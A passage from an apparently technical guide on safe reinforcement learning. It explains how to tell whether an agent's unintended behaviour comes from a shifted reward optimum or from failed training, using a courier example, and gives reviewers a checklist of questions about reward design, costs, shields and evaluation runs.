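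### Telling a moved optimum from failed training

If the trained agent doesn't do what the designer intended, the designer can first check whether the intended policy scores higher than the agent under the full reward, which would mean training failed. Another test is to start training from the intended policy. The designer scripts that policy or trains a network to imitate it, lets the value estimates settle while the policy stays fixed, and then trains as usual.

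| What the agent does | Return under the full reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons the intended policy | Rises | The optimum is elsewhere |
| Abandons the intended policy | Falls | Learning is unstable |
| Keeps the intended policy | Stays about the same | No better policy is within easy reach |

With a proximity charge of 1, a courier that starts on the long route returns −1 and should leave it. With a breakage penalty of 50, it should stay. Staying is weaker evidence than leaving, because an agent that explores little may never try the alternative, so it helps to start other runs from waiting and from the short route. If the courier with the breakage penalty stays on the long route when it starts there, but never leaves the bay when it starts by waiting, the problem is exploration. In that case, a good starting policy is also the remedy, as Knox and colleagues suggest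 for cars that learn not to move.

Differences between runs can also show that training failed. On a task with a four-legged robot, Spoor and colleagues' fixed multiplier gave an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, although the costs were all close to zero. Runs with nearly the same cost but returns thousands of points apart can't all be near the optimum, so training failed in at least some of them.

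Another method's results can also help show whether the optimum has moved. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that Lagrangian methods earned little reward with a cost limit of 0, and attributes this to unstable training. The paper's own method earned far more reward while incurring very little cost. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the method's cost was not exactly zero.

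### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who has only a written report can still ask the following questions.

1. Does it name the intended behaviour and give the full reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run? Without these, nobody else can score a policy by hand.
2. Under that reward, does waiting, looping or ending early score higher than the intended behaviour? If so, better training won't help.
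3. Does it show task return, cost and completed tasks separately? A rising total is compatible with a robot that has stopped working.
4. How did the designers choose the coefficient? A single value, or a few values far apart, says little about the values in between.
5. Did the agent without the safety term have the same algorithm, network size and training time? Otherwise the difference may come from any of these.
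6. Who or what measured the harm, and over how many runs? Zero failures in 30 runs is weak evidence of safety.
7. If there was a shield, how often did it intervene, and what did the policy do without it?
8. If the designers call the term harmless shaping, what is the potential, and is it zero wherever a run can end?
9. If the agent performed badly, how did the intended policy score under the same reward? Without that number, the reviewer can't tell whether to blame the reward or the training.
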